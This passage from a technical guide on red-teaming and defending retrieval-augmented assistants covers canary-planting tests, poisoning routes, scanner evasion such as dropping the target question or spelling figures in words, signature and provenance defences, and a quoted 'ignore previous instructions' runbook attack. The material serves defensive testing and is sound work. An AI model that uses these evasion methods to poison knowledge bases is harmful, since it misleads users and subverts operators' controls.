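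Two controls make a missing canary easier to interpret. For the control document, an approved author, such as the human resources manager, plants a canary of the same form by the same route on the same day. If that canary doesn't arrive either, the intern's missing canary isn't evidence that anything blocked the intern. For the control question, the tester asks about something in an old, genuine page, such as the canteen's opening hours, to confirm that the reader's account and the assistant are working. The tester also asks every canary question once before planting anything, because a chance answer of 47 would otherwise look like a successful attack.

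### The procedure

1. Get permission for each route, and save a snapshot of the index or set up a copy.
2. Create the writer and reader accounts, and ask all the questions once as the reader.
3. Plant the canaries by each route from the writer's account, recording the time, place and marker of each. Have the approved author plant the control documents.
4. Wait for at least one full indexing cycle on each route, and until the control document is searchable.
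5. Ask the control question and the canary questions as the reader, then ask the canary questions as the writer if the writer can use the assistant.
6. Delete the canaries at the source, wait for another full cycle, and ask again.

A full indexing cycle is longer than the interval in the settings. If Brackwater's wiki connector runs every hour and takes 20 minutes, a page saved just after a run starts may take 80 minutes to become searchable. The control document's appearance in search is a more reliable sign than the schedule that a cycle has finished, though a route with a review step can hold an intern's text for longer than a manager's.

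The reader should ask first because of caching. AppSec Labs warns that an application may store answers under the question alone and serve one user's answer to another. If the writer asks about the Tarnbrook valve cover first, the reader may receive the writer's stored answer, and the tester will record a retrieval that didn't happen. Each question also needs a new conversation so the model can't repeat a number from earlier in the chat.

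These questions name the invented thing, which makes retrieval much easier than it would be for an attacker who has to guess what people will ask. They are suitable for testing whether a route is open, but they don't measure how often a planted text would turn up in ordinary use.

The second round of questions tests deletion. OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to confirm that deleting, correcting or restricting access to a document takes effect in the original source, the index and any cache. Trail of Bits found no deletion process in Ask Astro, so a tester there would have kept retrieving canaries long after removing the forum posts. If a canary is still searchable at Brackwater after a full cycle, the tester should keep repeating the questions until it disappears and record how long that took.

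### Where a canary can stop

A single pass or fail for each canary hides most of what the test can find out. The tester should record seven outcomes separately.

| Outcome | Where to look | Likely explanation if the canary gets no further |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The source, from another account, after any review | The writer lacks permission, or a reviewer or filter refused the text |
| Extracted | The extractor's output or the ingestion log | The connector skips this place or file type, or the parser couldn't read the file |
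| Indexed | A direct search of the index for the marker | A check rejected the text, the indexing job failed, or the cycle isn't over |
| Retrieved for the writer | The retrieval log for the writer's question | The chunk ranks below the top k, or a chunk boundary split it |
| Retrieved for another user | The retrieval log for the reader's question | The reader has no permission to see the document |
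| Cited | The links below the answer | The assistant lists only some of its sources |
| Used in the answer | The answer itself | The model ignored the passage, or an output filter removed it |

Only some of these explanations for a missing canary are defences. A reviewer who refuses a canary has protected the index. If the parser can't read a scanned image, that file stays out, but an attacker can type the same sentence into a text file. The tester should look for the rule or person that stopped each canary and, if there is none, treat the route as untested.

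Either of the last two outcomes can occur without the other. Slack's assistant used a planted message without citing it, and an assistant can cite a page without repeating anything from it. The fourth outcome stays blank for outsiders who can send an email but can't ask the assistant anything.

Many testers see only the answers, and an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a document was kept out of the index. The canary may be indexed but rank sixth when the system retrieves five chunks. The model may have received it but used another passage, or the assistant may have returned an answer cached before the canary was indexed. In each case the canary is still in the index and could affect the answer to a differently worded question, or to the same question after the operator changes the system to retrieve ten chunks.

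In an example report in the *raginject* documentation, the tool planted 52 documents containing instructions. The search step returned 19 of them, and the model obeyed the instructions in 11. Someone reading only the model's answers would count 41 failed attacks, but in 33 of those the model never received the document, and it resisted only the other eight.

AppSec Labs therefore asks the operator for the retrieval trace, the record of which chunks went to the model for a given answer. Without it, the tester can still report successes, since a marker in the answer shows that the marked content reached the model, but usually can't tell what a failure means.

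### Variants that change the result

A canary in a new wiki page tests only one thing the intern can do. Small changes in how the text arrives can change the outcome, so each variant needs its own batch of canaries.

Some sources index a page only after someone has approved it. To test what the approval covers, the intern submits a harmless page, waits for it to be approved and indexed, and then adds the canary sentence. If the sentence reaches the reader, the approval covered only the first version. The tester should also check whether the original page stays indexed while an edit awaits approval. If the pipeline removes it, the intern can remove genuine information from the assistant's answers by submitting an edit.

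A change in sharing can matter even when the text stays the same. The intern saves a file in a private folder, later shares it with the whole company, and then makes it private again. The reader asks about the file before the first change and after each one. Connectors that look only for changed text may miss a new sharing setting for days, while others update permissions within minutes. A connector that widens access quickly but narrows it slowly leaves the file exposed to the whole company after the intern has made it private.

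Comments and attachments often follow different rules from the page they belong to. Brackwater might let only human resources edit the expenses page but leave comments open. If the connector appends comments to the page's text, the intern's sentence can end up in the same chunk as the official deadline, under the page's address. Attachments bring in file types that nobody considered. AppSec Labs tests what the ingestion software will open, including archives, embedded objects and remote addresses, and counts any undocumented type it accepts as a finding.

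To check whether hidden text gets indexed, the tester uses a canary document with two markers. One goes in an ordinary sentence and the other goes where most people don't look, such as the document's properties, a speaker note or white text on a white background. If queries retrieve both markers, a reviewer who read the page on screen approved text they hadn't seen. If queries retrieve only the visible marker, the extractor dropped the hidden one.

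For a departed contractor, the tester has to check whether the old account can still write anything, perhaps through a saved login, an access token or a sharing link. A canary planted after the company withdraws the rights should fail at the first outcome. The tester also has to check what happens to canaries the contractor planted while still employed. These will usually stay searchable, and often they should, since most companies want to keep what former staff wrote. This becomes a problem if the contractor was dismissed for tampering and no one can find the rest of the contractor's pages.

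The OWASP AI Exchange's list of RAG tests includes no tests for edits after approval or for withdrawn accounts, so a tester who follows only that list will miss both.

### Sixty canaries at Brackwater

In a hypothetical test, Brackwater's security team plants 60 canaries, five for each of 12 ways to add content. The team leaves out crawled pages and the parts feed because it doesn't have permission to test them, and live web search because Brackwater has no index of its own for it. It splits the wiki into pages, comments and attachments, and the code repositories into issues and code changes. The reader works in sales and receives the emails and calendar invitations.

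| Way of writing | Accepted | Indexed | Retrieved for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload to the staff assistant | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wiki page | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Wiki comment | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wiki attachment | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Shared drive | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Public chat channel | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Email | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Calendar invitation | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Repository issue | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Code change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
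| Support ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Web form | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total, of 60** | **40** | **33** | **21** |

The overall rate of 21 in 60, or 35%, is close to meaningless because it depends on how many canaries the team planted by each route. If the team had planted another five uploads in place of the web forms, and all five had got through, the rate would have been 43% on the same system. The useful result is that seven ways to get content indexed are open. A single canary is enough to show this for calendar invitations, because an outsider's text reached an employee's search results, and this can happen again until someone changes the system.

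The five rows that end in zero need more work. The human resources manager's control comment is also missing from the index, so the connector evidently doesn't copy anyone's comments. The repository issues are in the index, but sales staff can't access them, so the team chose the wrong reader and has to repeat that test with an engineer. The support agents never marked the five tickets as solved because the questions made no sense to them, and a more believable ticket might well have got through. The web form's bot check refused all five submissions because a script filled in the form, but a person could fill it in by hand. Only the code changes met a working defence, because a developer read and rejected them.

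The log also shows why the reader didn't receive seven canaries that they should have. The team wrote all 60 from one template, as statements about rivets on valve covers, and because the system retrieves only five chunks, several canaries pushed one another out of the results. Sentences on 60 different subjects would have avoided this.

### What zero successes can rule out

One success is enough to prove a route open. No number of failures proves it closed, but failures do limit how often attempts like those could be succeeding. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of getting through, and no attempt affects another. The chance that all n attempts fail is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

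p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

With five attempts, a route that lets in 45% of canaries would still produce five failures in a row about one time in 20. Brackwater's zeros are therefore weak evidence, even before considering the reasons for them. For 30 or more attempts, 3 divided by the number of attempts closely approximates the success rate that would still produce only failures one time in 20 (3/60 = 5%).

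A bound of 4.9% also offers limited reassurance, because attackers can try again. If the true rate were 4.9%, someone who submitted 60 texts would have a 95% chance of getting at least one indexed. A low rate per attempt protects a source only if the source also limits attempts or somebody notices the failures.

The assumption of independence often fails in this kind of test. A filter with fixed rules gives the same result for the same text every time, so 60 copies of one sentence amount to a single attempt. Canaries can also all fail together because they came from one account that lacks a licence, or because the indexing job crashed on the night they were submitted. If the 60 canaries form 12 batches and everything in a batch succeeds or fails together, there are only 12 attempts, and the bound is 22% instead of 4.9%. OWASP AI Exchange recommends repeated runs because models vary from one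 run to the next. Asking about the same canary ten times does improve the estimate of how often the model uses the text, but it still counts as one attempt because the text entered the index only once.

Pooling across routes has a similar weakness. If all 12 of Brackwater's rows had ended in zero, the 4.9% bound would apply only to the average across routes, and any one route could still be letting in up to 45%. To get every route below 5%, the team would need to plant about 60 varied canaries on each, or 720 in all. It is usually quicker to read the permission settings and find out why the canary stopped.

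The bound also applies only to texts like the ones the tester planted. If a spam filter catches sixty crude canaries, the tester can't infer from this how likely someone who has studied the filter is to get content past it.

### What the tools do for the tester

Software can automate parts of this work, mostly those that come after the text is indexed. promptfoo, a tool for testing language-model applications, generates poisoned versions of some of the company's documents. According to promptfoo's documentation, the tester then adds these to the knowledge base and runs a scan that compares the answers with the results the poison was meant to produce. The command that generates the documents sends their full text and the user's account email to a remote service, and there is no local alternative. Brackwater could try it on documents that aren't sensitive, but should think carefully before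 using it on files such as payroll records.

*raginject* (version 0.12.0) automates more. In mode A, it writes a document into the store, asks a question, checks whether the system returned the document as a source, judges the answer, and deletes the document. It has 52 built-in test documents for instructions and seven more for ranking alone. Its default, mode B, skips the store and gives the text directly to the model. The published scores for five models, which range from 0.21 to 0.90 without any defence, come from mode B, so they don't measure whether a user can get content into the store.

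| Step | promptfoo | *raginject*, mode A | AppSec Labs, case AI-RAG-02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the test text | Automatic | Automatic, from a fixed set | Tester |
| Planting it | Tester | Automatic, through code that the tester supplies | Tester, with write access to an indexed source |
| Waiting for the indexing cycle | Tester | No separate step | Tester |
| Asking as a different user | Depends on the setup | Depends on the setup | Tester, from a second account |
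| Checking retrieval | Not part of the described scan | Automatic, if the system returns its sources | Tester |
| Judging the answer | Automatic | Automatic | Tester |
| Removing the text | Tester | Automatic | Operator rebuilds the index |

The row on planting matters most here. In the example code for *raginject*, the tool writes directly to the vector store, which only Brackwater's two administrators can do. The run would therefore work even on a system where no intern could get content indexed. promptfoo is less automated but easier to use for an access test, because the tester does the planting and can log in as the intern and use the wiki.

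A tester could adapt *raginject* by writing a connection that saves each document as a wiki page from the intern's account and waits for the connector to run. However, the tool plants and removes a document for every question, so 52 documents at up to an hour each could take about two days. It also excludes any document that the search step didn't return, on the principle that "a defense that was never tested isn't a defense that held". That is right for measuring the model, but in an access test it would hide the result, because a canary that a reviewer refused would count as an error.

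Two of the tool's own measurements are useful for designing canaries. On a corpus of 3,914 pages, copies of real pages with a test instruction inserted reached the top four only about half the time, because the originals competed with them. Putting the question at the front of the copy raised this to 12 of 12, though by the same calculation as above, the true rate could be as low as 78%. The default scoring again uses string matching, so one model lost eight points for quoting instructions it had refused to follow. This matters less in an access test, because a quoted canary has still reached the reader.

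An October 2026 comparison in *raginject*'s documentation lists garak, PyRIT and Giskard, three tools for testing models and their applications, as having no built-in way to plant documents in a real store. The comparison comes from a competitor, and anyone can extend these tools. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* describes PyRIT's uses for testing agents, including for memory poisoning, and reports gaps in automated testing.

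AppSec Labs rates its access test as manual because the attack involves two users and an indexing cycle, so a tool that sends a request and reads the response can't carry it out. Of its six retrieval cases, it rates five as manual and one, on what the ingestion software will fetch and open, as partly automatic.

### What the testing guides cover

The OWASP AI Exchange guide comes closest of the current guides to the procedure above. It tells testers to add or edit documents through access an attacker would realistically have, such as a wiki edit, an upload to a shared drive, a ticket comment or a crawled page. It also tells them to query the index directly with different users' credentials, because a search step that returns a chunk the user isn't allowed to see has already failed, even if the model doesn't repeat it. Testers must also report any ingestion path they didn't test as a finding,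 so the Brackwater report should include the crawled pages and the parts feed alongside the seven open routes.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (Huang, 2025), published with OWASP AI Exchange, has seven groups of tests for knowledge base poisoning. They cover recovery well, with checks for backups, rollback and the detection of unauthorised changes, and they include altering an external source that the agent reads. But the tests of the update mechanism check whether the system rejects unauthorised updates. The intern who edits the expenses page is authorised to do so, so Brackwater could pass those tests while the page remained open to poisoning. The guide also doesn't set out separate outcomes for each planted document.

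None of the 32 tests in OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has document ingestion in its title. The closest are the tests for indirect prompt injection and embedding manipulation.

Test reports often label findings with numbers from OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, and OWASP (2026) released a new edition in August. AppSec Labs still uses the 2025 numbers, in which *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* is eighth. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists that category ninth and hidden context exposure eighth. Data and model poisoning has moved from fourth to fifth. Brackwater's engineers could now turn to the wrong page if a finding is labelled only "LLM08", so the label needs to include the year.

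## Checking content before it becomes searchable

Brackwater's test found seven open routes into its index. The company could disconnect those sources, but its staff use the assistant to search the wiki, chat and email. The alternative is admission control, the rules and checks that determine whether content may become searchable. The table compares six kinds, mostly using the travel-expenses page as the example.

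| Control | What it stops | What it lets through | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting writers | An intern's edit to the page | A mistake by human resources, or an edit from a stolen account | Other staff can't correct errors they notice |
| Human review | Changes that the reviewer recognises as wrong | Plausible errors, and hidden text | Hours or days of delay, and the reviewers' time |
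| Separate indexes by trust | A chat message that competes with official policy | Anything false in the trusted index | Answers that exist only in the less trusted sources |
| Content scanning | Text that resembles known attacks | False statements in ordinary wording | Usually under a second of delay, and the genuine pages it wrongly rejects |
| Approved file hashes | New files, and altered copies of approved ones | False files that someone approved | Every genuine update, until someone approves it |
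| Signatures | Unsigned files and forged signatures | False files signed with a valid key | Managing the keys, and every genuine file that nobody has signed |

### Writers, reviewers and approved files

Restricting who can edit the expenses page is not enough, because the intern can create a new page about the filing deadline that outranks the official one. The restriction has to cover everything the assistant searches when someone asks about expenses, which in practice means a separate index for policies. Software then has to choose which index to search for each question, and it will sometimes choose wrongly. If the assistant falls back on chat messages whenever the policy index returns nothing, the intern can again influence its answers by posting in chat.

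Human review is too slow for a whole wiki. If Brackwater's staff change 200 pages a day and a reviewer needs three minutes for each, the work takes ten hours a day. Review is practical for a few dozen policy pages that rarely change. It also has to finish before indexing, since a planted file can change answers within minutes.

Once someone has approved a file, the pipeline can recognise it by its cryptographic hash without judging the text again. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and changing one character produces a different hash. The pipeline can reject any file whose hash is not on the approved list, but this includes an approved PDF that someone has opened and saved again, if saving changed the file's internal data. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out that a hash list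 can't distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment. In its experiment, some unapproved text still reached the model through automatically generated descriptions.

### What content scanners recognise

A content scanner looks for signs of an attack in the text itself. One early proposal was to reject text with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable its wording is according to a language model. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, links this idea to early attacks, whose texts were often incoherent. Attackers now use language models to write text that reads smoothly. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites scores of 0.25 and 0.12 for perplexity filters against PoisonedRAG, where guessing would score 0.5. The planted texts looked more natural than the genuine ones. Filters that remove exact duplicates caught none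 of them, because each text was different.

Mohanty's team built a scanner called the Ingest Guard, which blocks any document that scores 0.5 or more penalty points. A document gets points for repetitive wording, for containing the exact target question, for stock phrases such as a claim that records have been verified, and, if it is short, for containing a question-like sentence. On Natural Questions it blocked the planted texts for 99 of 100 questions. Together with two later layers of defence, it cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

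The team then left the target question out of the planted texts and gave each one an ordinary title. The guard blocked none of the 500 documents, because the question had accounted for each document's entire earlier score of exactly 0.5. The attack succeeded on 62% of questions, compared with 56% when there was no defence.

The guard did force the attacker to drop the question from the front of the text, where it had helped the attack. Without it, the success rate against an undefended system fell from 79% to 56% on Natural Questions, but only from 89% to 86% on HotpotQA. A company would benefit less from this pattern because it doesn't know in advance which questions an attacker will target.

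Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found the same weakness in filters that run after a user asks a question. They surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight had used planted texts containing the target question. When they deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's texts, 93% were still retrieved for their targets, but the share that the RAGuard filter missed rose from 19% to 76%.

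Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use, so readers can't tell how much genuine content the defence would remove. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, the rates for published defences ranged from 0.3% to 42%. One detector, DRS, can run before anyone asks a question. Its threshold was meant to reject 1% of genuine documents, but it rejected 10.3%. If that rate held for a 5,000-page wiki, about 500 genuine pages would be left out of search.

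Scanning for instructions is easier, at least when the instructions are blunt. *TriFleetRCA* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) includes such a scanner in a system that diagnoses faults in computer clusters. The system reads runbooks, the written procedures engineers follow during an outage, and anyone who can edit the company's wiki or runbook repository may be able to change them. The team planted a runbook with a command for the model to ignore its previous instructions and recommend deleting a whole section of the cluster.

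The guard, a short list of text patterns, rejected this runbook in all 80 runs. With the guard switched off, the runbook reached the model in all 20 runs, but the model never recommended the deletion. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the guard therefore prevented no harm in this experiment. Because all 80 rejections were of the same file, they amount to only one test of the guard. The team expects a runbook that presents the deletion as standard practice to get past the guard, but didn't test one. They also used only one model, and others may not refuse to recommend the deletion.

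### Signed admission and the insider

With signatures, a pipeline can check who approved a document without judging what it says. Software distributors already use them to show that a program came from its publisher and that nobody has altered it since. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, applies the idea to government assistants that answer questions about taxes and benefits. Admission has five steps:

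1. Software normalises the document by removing invisible characters, hidden text layers and web-page elements that browsers don't display. It flags the document if this removes more than 5% of the text, and blocks it above 20%.
2. It calculates a hash of the remaining text.
3. The publisher signs the hash, the name of the source and the time with a private key.
4. The document travels with an attestation, a record that contains these three items, the signature, a fingerprint of the key and a trust tier. The tier is 1.0 for sources such as the US Code and 0.1 for unknown ones.
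5. The pipeline checks the hash and the signature, and rejects the document if either is wrong or missing.

The signature doesn't cover the trust tier, so an attacker could change a tier that arrives with the document. A pipeline built this way should look up the tier from the source's name instead.

Patil estimates that the checks take about 6 milliseconds per document, or ten minutes for 100,000 documents. Lost content is a much bigger problem than the added time, because most government documents have no such signature and a strict pipeline would leave them out. Patil suggests admitting some of them at a lower trust level after weaker checks, such as confirming the web address. Patil has designed this part but not built it, and the prototype uses simulated signatures.

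In a test with 500 passages and 200 questions, signatures stopped every attack by an outsider and made no difference to insiders.

| Attack | Success rate, no defence | Success rate, signatures only |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider, no signature | 13.0% | 0% |
| Outsider, forged signature | 8.0% | 0% |
| Hidden text in a document | 8.5% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Insider with a valid key who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% |

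An insider's false document passes because every step works as intended. The hash matches the text, the source is genuine and the key is valid. The signature proves only that someone with the key approved these exact words. At Brackwater, that person could be a human resources manager with a grudge or a thief who has copied her key. Investigators would at least know which key to revoke.

RAGShield therefore also compares each new document with those already in the index. It flags a document that is similar but not identical to an authoritative one, has too few similar documents to support it, or is unusually far from the others on its subject. With these checks added, none of the insiders' new documents succeeded. But the first check measures only how close two vectors are, so it could easily flag a genuine change to a tax rule. Patil reports no false alarms on harmless questions, but that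 result does not show how the check handles genuine amendments.

In another of Patil's tests, the insider instead changed one number in each of 20 existing documents. The comparison checks skipped these documents because they weren't new, and the attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. Patil recommends recording the hash of every document and requiring a new signature after every change. That would catch an unsigned edit, but an insider who holds the key can sign the altered version.

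### Comparing numbers across sources

Comparing vectors is a poor way to detect a changed number. In a revised version of RAGShield, Patil altered figures in passages from the US tax agency, and the cosine similarity between the original and altered passages averaged 0.9996. The revision checks the figures directly.

During ingestion, software extracts each figure and what it refers to, such as the standard deduction for a single person, and records the values from different sources in a registry. When the assistant later retrieves a passage, the software compares its figures with the values most sources give. If they conflict, the software replaces the passage with one from the most trusted source that gives the agreed value. A calendar records when each figure normally changes, so a new tax threshold triggers an alert in March but not in November.

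Patil tested this check on 2,742 tax passages and 430 altered figures. None of the altered figures got through, whereas 82% did when comparing vectors was the only defence. The check depends on several independent sources publishing the same figure, most of them being right, and the extraction rules recognising the figure.

The last assumption failed most clearly. An attacker who knew the rules evaded them in 31% of 139 trials by writing figures in words, abbreviating them or giving them as a percentage of last year's amount. Every time the attacker succeeded, the software had failed to extract the figure.

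A separate test corrupted the registry, which held three sources for each figure. Detection was 83% with three correct sources, 88% when two were corrupt and 46% when all three were. Detection rose slightly at first because disagreement between sources triggers an alert, even when the system then marks the correct value as wrong. Since detection was only 83% with an intact registry, the perfect result on the tax passages probably overstates how well the method works.

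Brackwater would get little help from such a registry on the expenses deadline. If the "30 days" in the staff handbook and the induction slides was copied from the wiki page, the three documents have only one source. If someone then updates the copies from a poisoned version of that page, all three will list the deadline as 90 days.

### When text is searchable before the check ends

A pipeline can keep a new document out of search until its checks finish, or make it searchable immediately and remove it if it fails them. The second option suits services that need fresh information, but planted text can affect answers while the checks run. If documents arrive faster than the checker can process them, a queue forms and planted text stays searchable for longer. An attacker might be able to cause the queue by uploading thousands of harmless files.

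*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that puts a time limit on the exposure. Each item is in one of four states.

| State | Searchable | How an item enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional | Yes | It passes a quick first check on arrival |
| Trusted | Yes | The full check approves it |
| Hidden | No | The deadline passes without an approval |
| Revoked | No | Someone withdraws an approved item, for example because its source was compromised |

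If the checker approves a hidden item after the deadline, the item becomes trusted without returning to the provisional state, so each item has only one period of unchecked exposure. An approval counts as late if the system saves it after the deadline, even if the checker reached it before then.

The protocol guarantees the following limit:

E_u ≤ T_p + δ_hide

E_u is how long an item stays searchable without approval. T_p is the time limit, counted from when the item first becomes searchable, and δ_hide is the delay between that deadline and when searches stop returning the item. With a 60-second limit and a half-second delay, an unapproved item stays searchable for at most 60.5 seconds.

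The delay depends on how the system hides items. Xu and colleagues keep the states in a separate store and check every search result against it, so a change takes effect almost immediately. They also measured filtering inside the vector database. With two of the database's looser consistency settings, 95% of items disappeared within about 0.43 seconds. That delay adds little to a limit of one minute, but more than 40% to a limit of one second.

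The timer that enforces the time limit must not share a queue with the checker. Suppose the limit is 60 seconds, 500 documents are waiting, and each check takes five seconds. If the job that hides an expired item goes to the back of that queue, the item stays searchable for almost 42 minutes. A separate timer hides it after 60 seconds, because hiding an item doesn't depend on whether it is good or bad. When Xu's team simulated a backlog 50 times as long as the time limit, items stayed exposed for about one time limit with a separate timer and for 50 with a shared queue.

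### The backlog experiment and wrong approvals

To measure the effect on searches, the team indexed 600 posts from old internet discussion groups, planted texts written to match particular questions, and slowed the checker down. The checker's verdicts were always correct in this experiment, so that only the timing varied. When new items were searchable immediately with no deadline, searches returned planted texts a median of 34 times across five runs. A one-second deadline reduced the median to 7. When the checker kept up with incoming documents, the median was 3 with or without the deadline, because the checks finished before the deadline.

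Checking everything first brought the number to zero but made genuine documents slower to appear. Under the backlog, they took 6.3 seconds to become searchable, compared with 3 milliseconds under the protocol. But in every run under the protocol, all six new genuine documents reached the deadline before the checker got to them, and the system hid them. Five came back after a typical gap of 5.3 seconds, and the sixth was still missing when the measurement ended.

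Checking first is better for Brackwater, because its fastest connectors already take five minutes and nobody would notice another six seconds. The protocol makes more sense for a feed of security alerts or market news. It works badly with human review. If a reviewer needs a day, a one-minute limit hides nearly every new document until the next day, and a one-day limit leaves a false document searchable for a day.

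The protocol limits exposure only while content is unchecked. If the checker wrongly approves a planted text, the text becomes trusted and stays searchable, however short the deadline. When Xu's team made the checker wrongly approve three of the planted texts, the median number of poisoned retrievals rose from 7 to 15.

In testing, a real detector often made such mistakes, missing 63 of 192 poisoned items and refusing 65 of 320 genuine ones. It caught 125 of 128 texts made by the method it was tuned for, but only 4 of 64 in which the attacker had added natural-sounding text at the end. In a replay of 300 admissions using its decisions, the detector approved 38 poisoned items, and all 38 were still searchable when the test ended, even under the policy of checking everything first. After a wrong approval, someone has to discover the mistake and revoke the item, along with anything else from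 the same source or batch, which is possible only if the index still records where each item came from.

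## How provenance is recorded and how re-indexing loses it

To trace everything else that came from a bad source, Brackwater needs a provenance record for every chunk, and that record must stay correct through every copy, conversion and rebuild. Search doesn't depend on the record, so an error in it can go unnoticed for years.

### What to record for each chunk

A usable record for the chunk with the intern's edit to the expenses page might look like this. The values are invented.

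| Field | Value | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Source and version | Wiki page 4182, revision 17 | The wiki, when the connector copies the page |
| Author | T. Reyes, intern | The wiki's edit history |
| Arrival route | Wiki connector | The connector's settings |
| Submitting identity | svc-wiki | The login that the pipeline checked |
| Approval | Revision 12 only, by the human resources manager | The review tool's log |
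| Content hash | 9f3c… | A calculation on the extracted text |
| Parent document | Page 4182, characters 0 to 1,140 | The chunking program |
| Extraction and embedding versions | Extractor 2.3, embedding model A | The pipeline's settings |
| Trust label | Staff-written, unreviewed | A written rule, applied to the route and the approval |

The author and the submitting identity need separate fields because they are often different. The intern wrote this text, but the connector's account submitted it to the pipeline. When an employee uploads a supplier's PDF, the supplier is the author and the employee is the submitter.

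The approval record has to identify the revision that the reviewer read. A field with only "approved: yes" would also cover edits made after the review. For rules and prices, the version information should include the date they take effect, so that an assistant doesn't present next year's rule as the current one.

It helps to store two hashes. The pipeline can check a hash of the original file against a list of approved files, and an investigator can use a hash of the chunk's text to find the same passage after a rebuild has given it a new ID.

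A written rule should determine the trust label from the other fields. For example, a wiki page could count as official policy if human resources approved that exact revision. The pipeline can then recalculate every label when the rule changes. The label describes only origin, so if human resources approves a page with the wrong deadline, the page still gets the highest label.

### Facts the pipeline observes and claims the author makes

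Some of these values could come from the document itself, where an attacker can write anything.

| Question | What the document's author can set | What a system can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | A byline, a PDF's author property, the sender's name shown on an email | The account that saved the revision, or the mail server's check of the sending domain |
| When? | The dates stored inside the file | The time the connector first copied it |
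| Who approved it? | A line reading "Approved by human resources" | The review log's entry for this revision |
| How much authority does it have? | A heading such as "Official policy" | A label calculated from the route and the approval |

Ask Astro's template bug and RAGShield's unsigned trust tiers both let an attacker set a value that the system should have observed for itself.

The author's claims are still worth keeping. A PDF's author property is often correct, and it may be the only clue to who wrote a supplier's manual. But the record should store it under a name such as "claimed author", and the rule that assigns trust labels should ignore it. If the pipeline puts file properties and its own values into one list of metadata, a file property named "trust_label" could overwrite the pipeline's own value.

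Even an observed value is only as reliable as the system that recorded it. The wiki's edit history identifies an account, but someone may have stolen the password, and an administrator may be able to rewrite the history. The pipeline can directly confirm only the login it checked, the connector that ran, the time, and the hash it calculated.

### Seven ways to lose the record

All the following changes could happen at Brackwater without an attacker.

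| Event | Record before | Record after |
|---|---|---|
| The connector copies a wiki page | Author: T. Reyes, intern | Author: svc-wiki |
| A helpdesk tool saves a customer's attachment to a shared drive as a PDF | Author: outside customer. Route: support ticket | Owner: D. Cole, support agent. Route: shared drive |
| One chunk covers several chat messages | Message 1: finance manager. Message 2: contractor | Author: finance manager |
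| Deduplication finds the same sentence twice | Copy 1: web form. Copy 2: policy folder | One chunk. Source: policy folder |
| A new index has fewer fields | Author, revision, route, approval | Author, revision |
| An import fills in blanks | Trust label: blank | Trust label: internal |
| A rebuild adds new chunks without deleting the old ones | Revision 16: 30 days | Revision 16: 30 days. Revision 17: 90 days. Both searchable |

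If the connector lets the index fill in the author from the account that made the request, every wiki page is listed under the connector's account, and a search for the intern's other edits returns nothing. Brackwater can still find the real author in the wiki's history as long as the record has the page number and revision. The source and version are therefore the first fields to protect.

**Copied and converted files.** The customer's PDF is harder to trace because the copy is a new file with a new hash, and nothing in it points to the ticket. To keep the link, the helpdesk tool would have to write the ticket number and the original's hash into the new record when it makes the copy. If an employee downloads the attachment and uploads it again by hand, no program records that link, and an investigator would have to look for files with similar text.

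**Mixed chunks.** A chat chunk can contain ten messages, but its record may have room for only one author. Brackwater could start a new chunk whenever the author changes, but a reply such as "yes, that's fine" is useless without the question. It could instead list every contributor and give the chunk the lowest label among them. That is safer, but it marks down a lot of genuine text. If one message in 20 comes from an outsider, and these messages are spread at random, the share of ten-message chunks with at least one of them is

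1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

**Deduplication.** It makes sense to keep only one copy of a repeated sentence, but its record should list every place it came from. If only the policy folder's record survives, text that also came through a public web form looks purely internal. If only the web form's record survives, Brackwater may delete a genuine policy sentence when it clears out the web forms. An attacker could cause that deletion by submitting an exact copy of the policy before the connector reaches the original. The pipeline should delete the chunk only when all of its sources are gone.

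Fields often disappear when a company moves to a new index, because the import copies only those with matching names. Renaming "approved_by" to "approver" is enough to lose that field. Rebuilding from the original documents avoids this problem, but it can restore only the wiki page's text and edit history, not the route by which the page first arrived or any approval recorded only in the old index. Brackwater should keep those in a log outside the index, under the document's ID and revision.

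**Trusted defaults.** A blank provenance field shows that information is missing. Once an import has filled blanks with "internal", nobody can tell which labels came from a rule and which from the default. The customer's PDF could start as an outsider's attachment, become a support agent's file on the shared drive, lose the record of its route in the move to a new index, and come out labelled "internal". Imports should mark blanks as "unknown" and give those pages the lowest level of trust, although thousands of genuine pages may stay at that level until someone sorts them.

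When Brackwater reduces its chunk size, the rebuild splits every page into chunks at new boundaries. If it doesn't delete the old chunks, a question about expenses can retrieve both versions, and a false sentence that human resources removed from the wiki last month may still be searchable. An administrator who deletes everything on the list of new chunks will miss the old ones.

An eighth way, in which an AI agent summarises several documents and saves the result as its own note, belongs with agent memory.

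### What LangChain and LlamaIndex remember between runs

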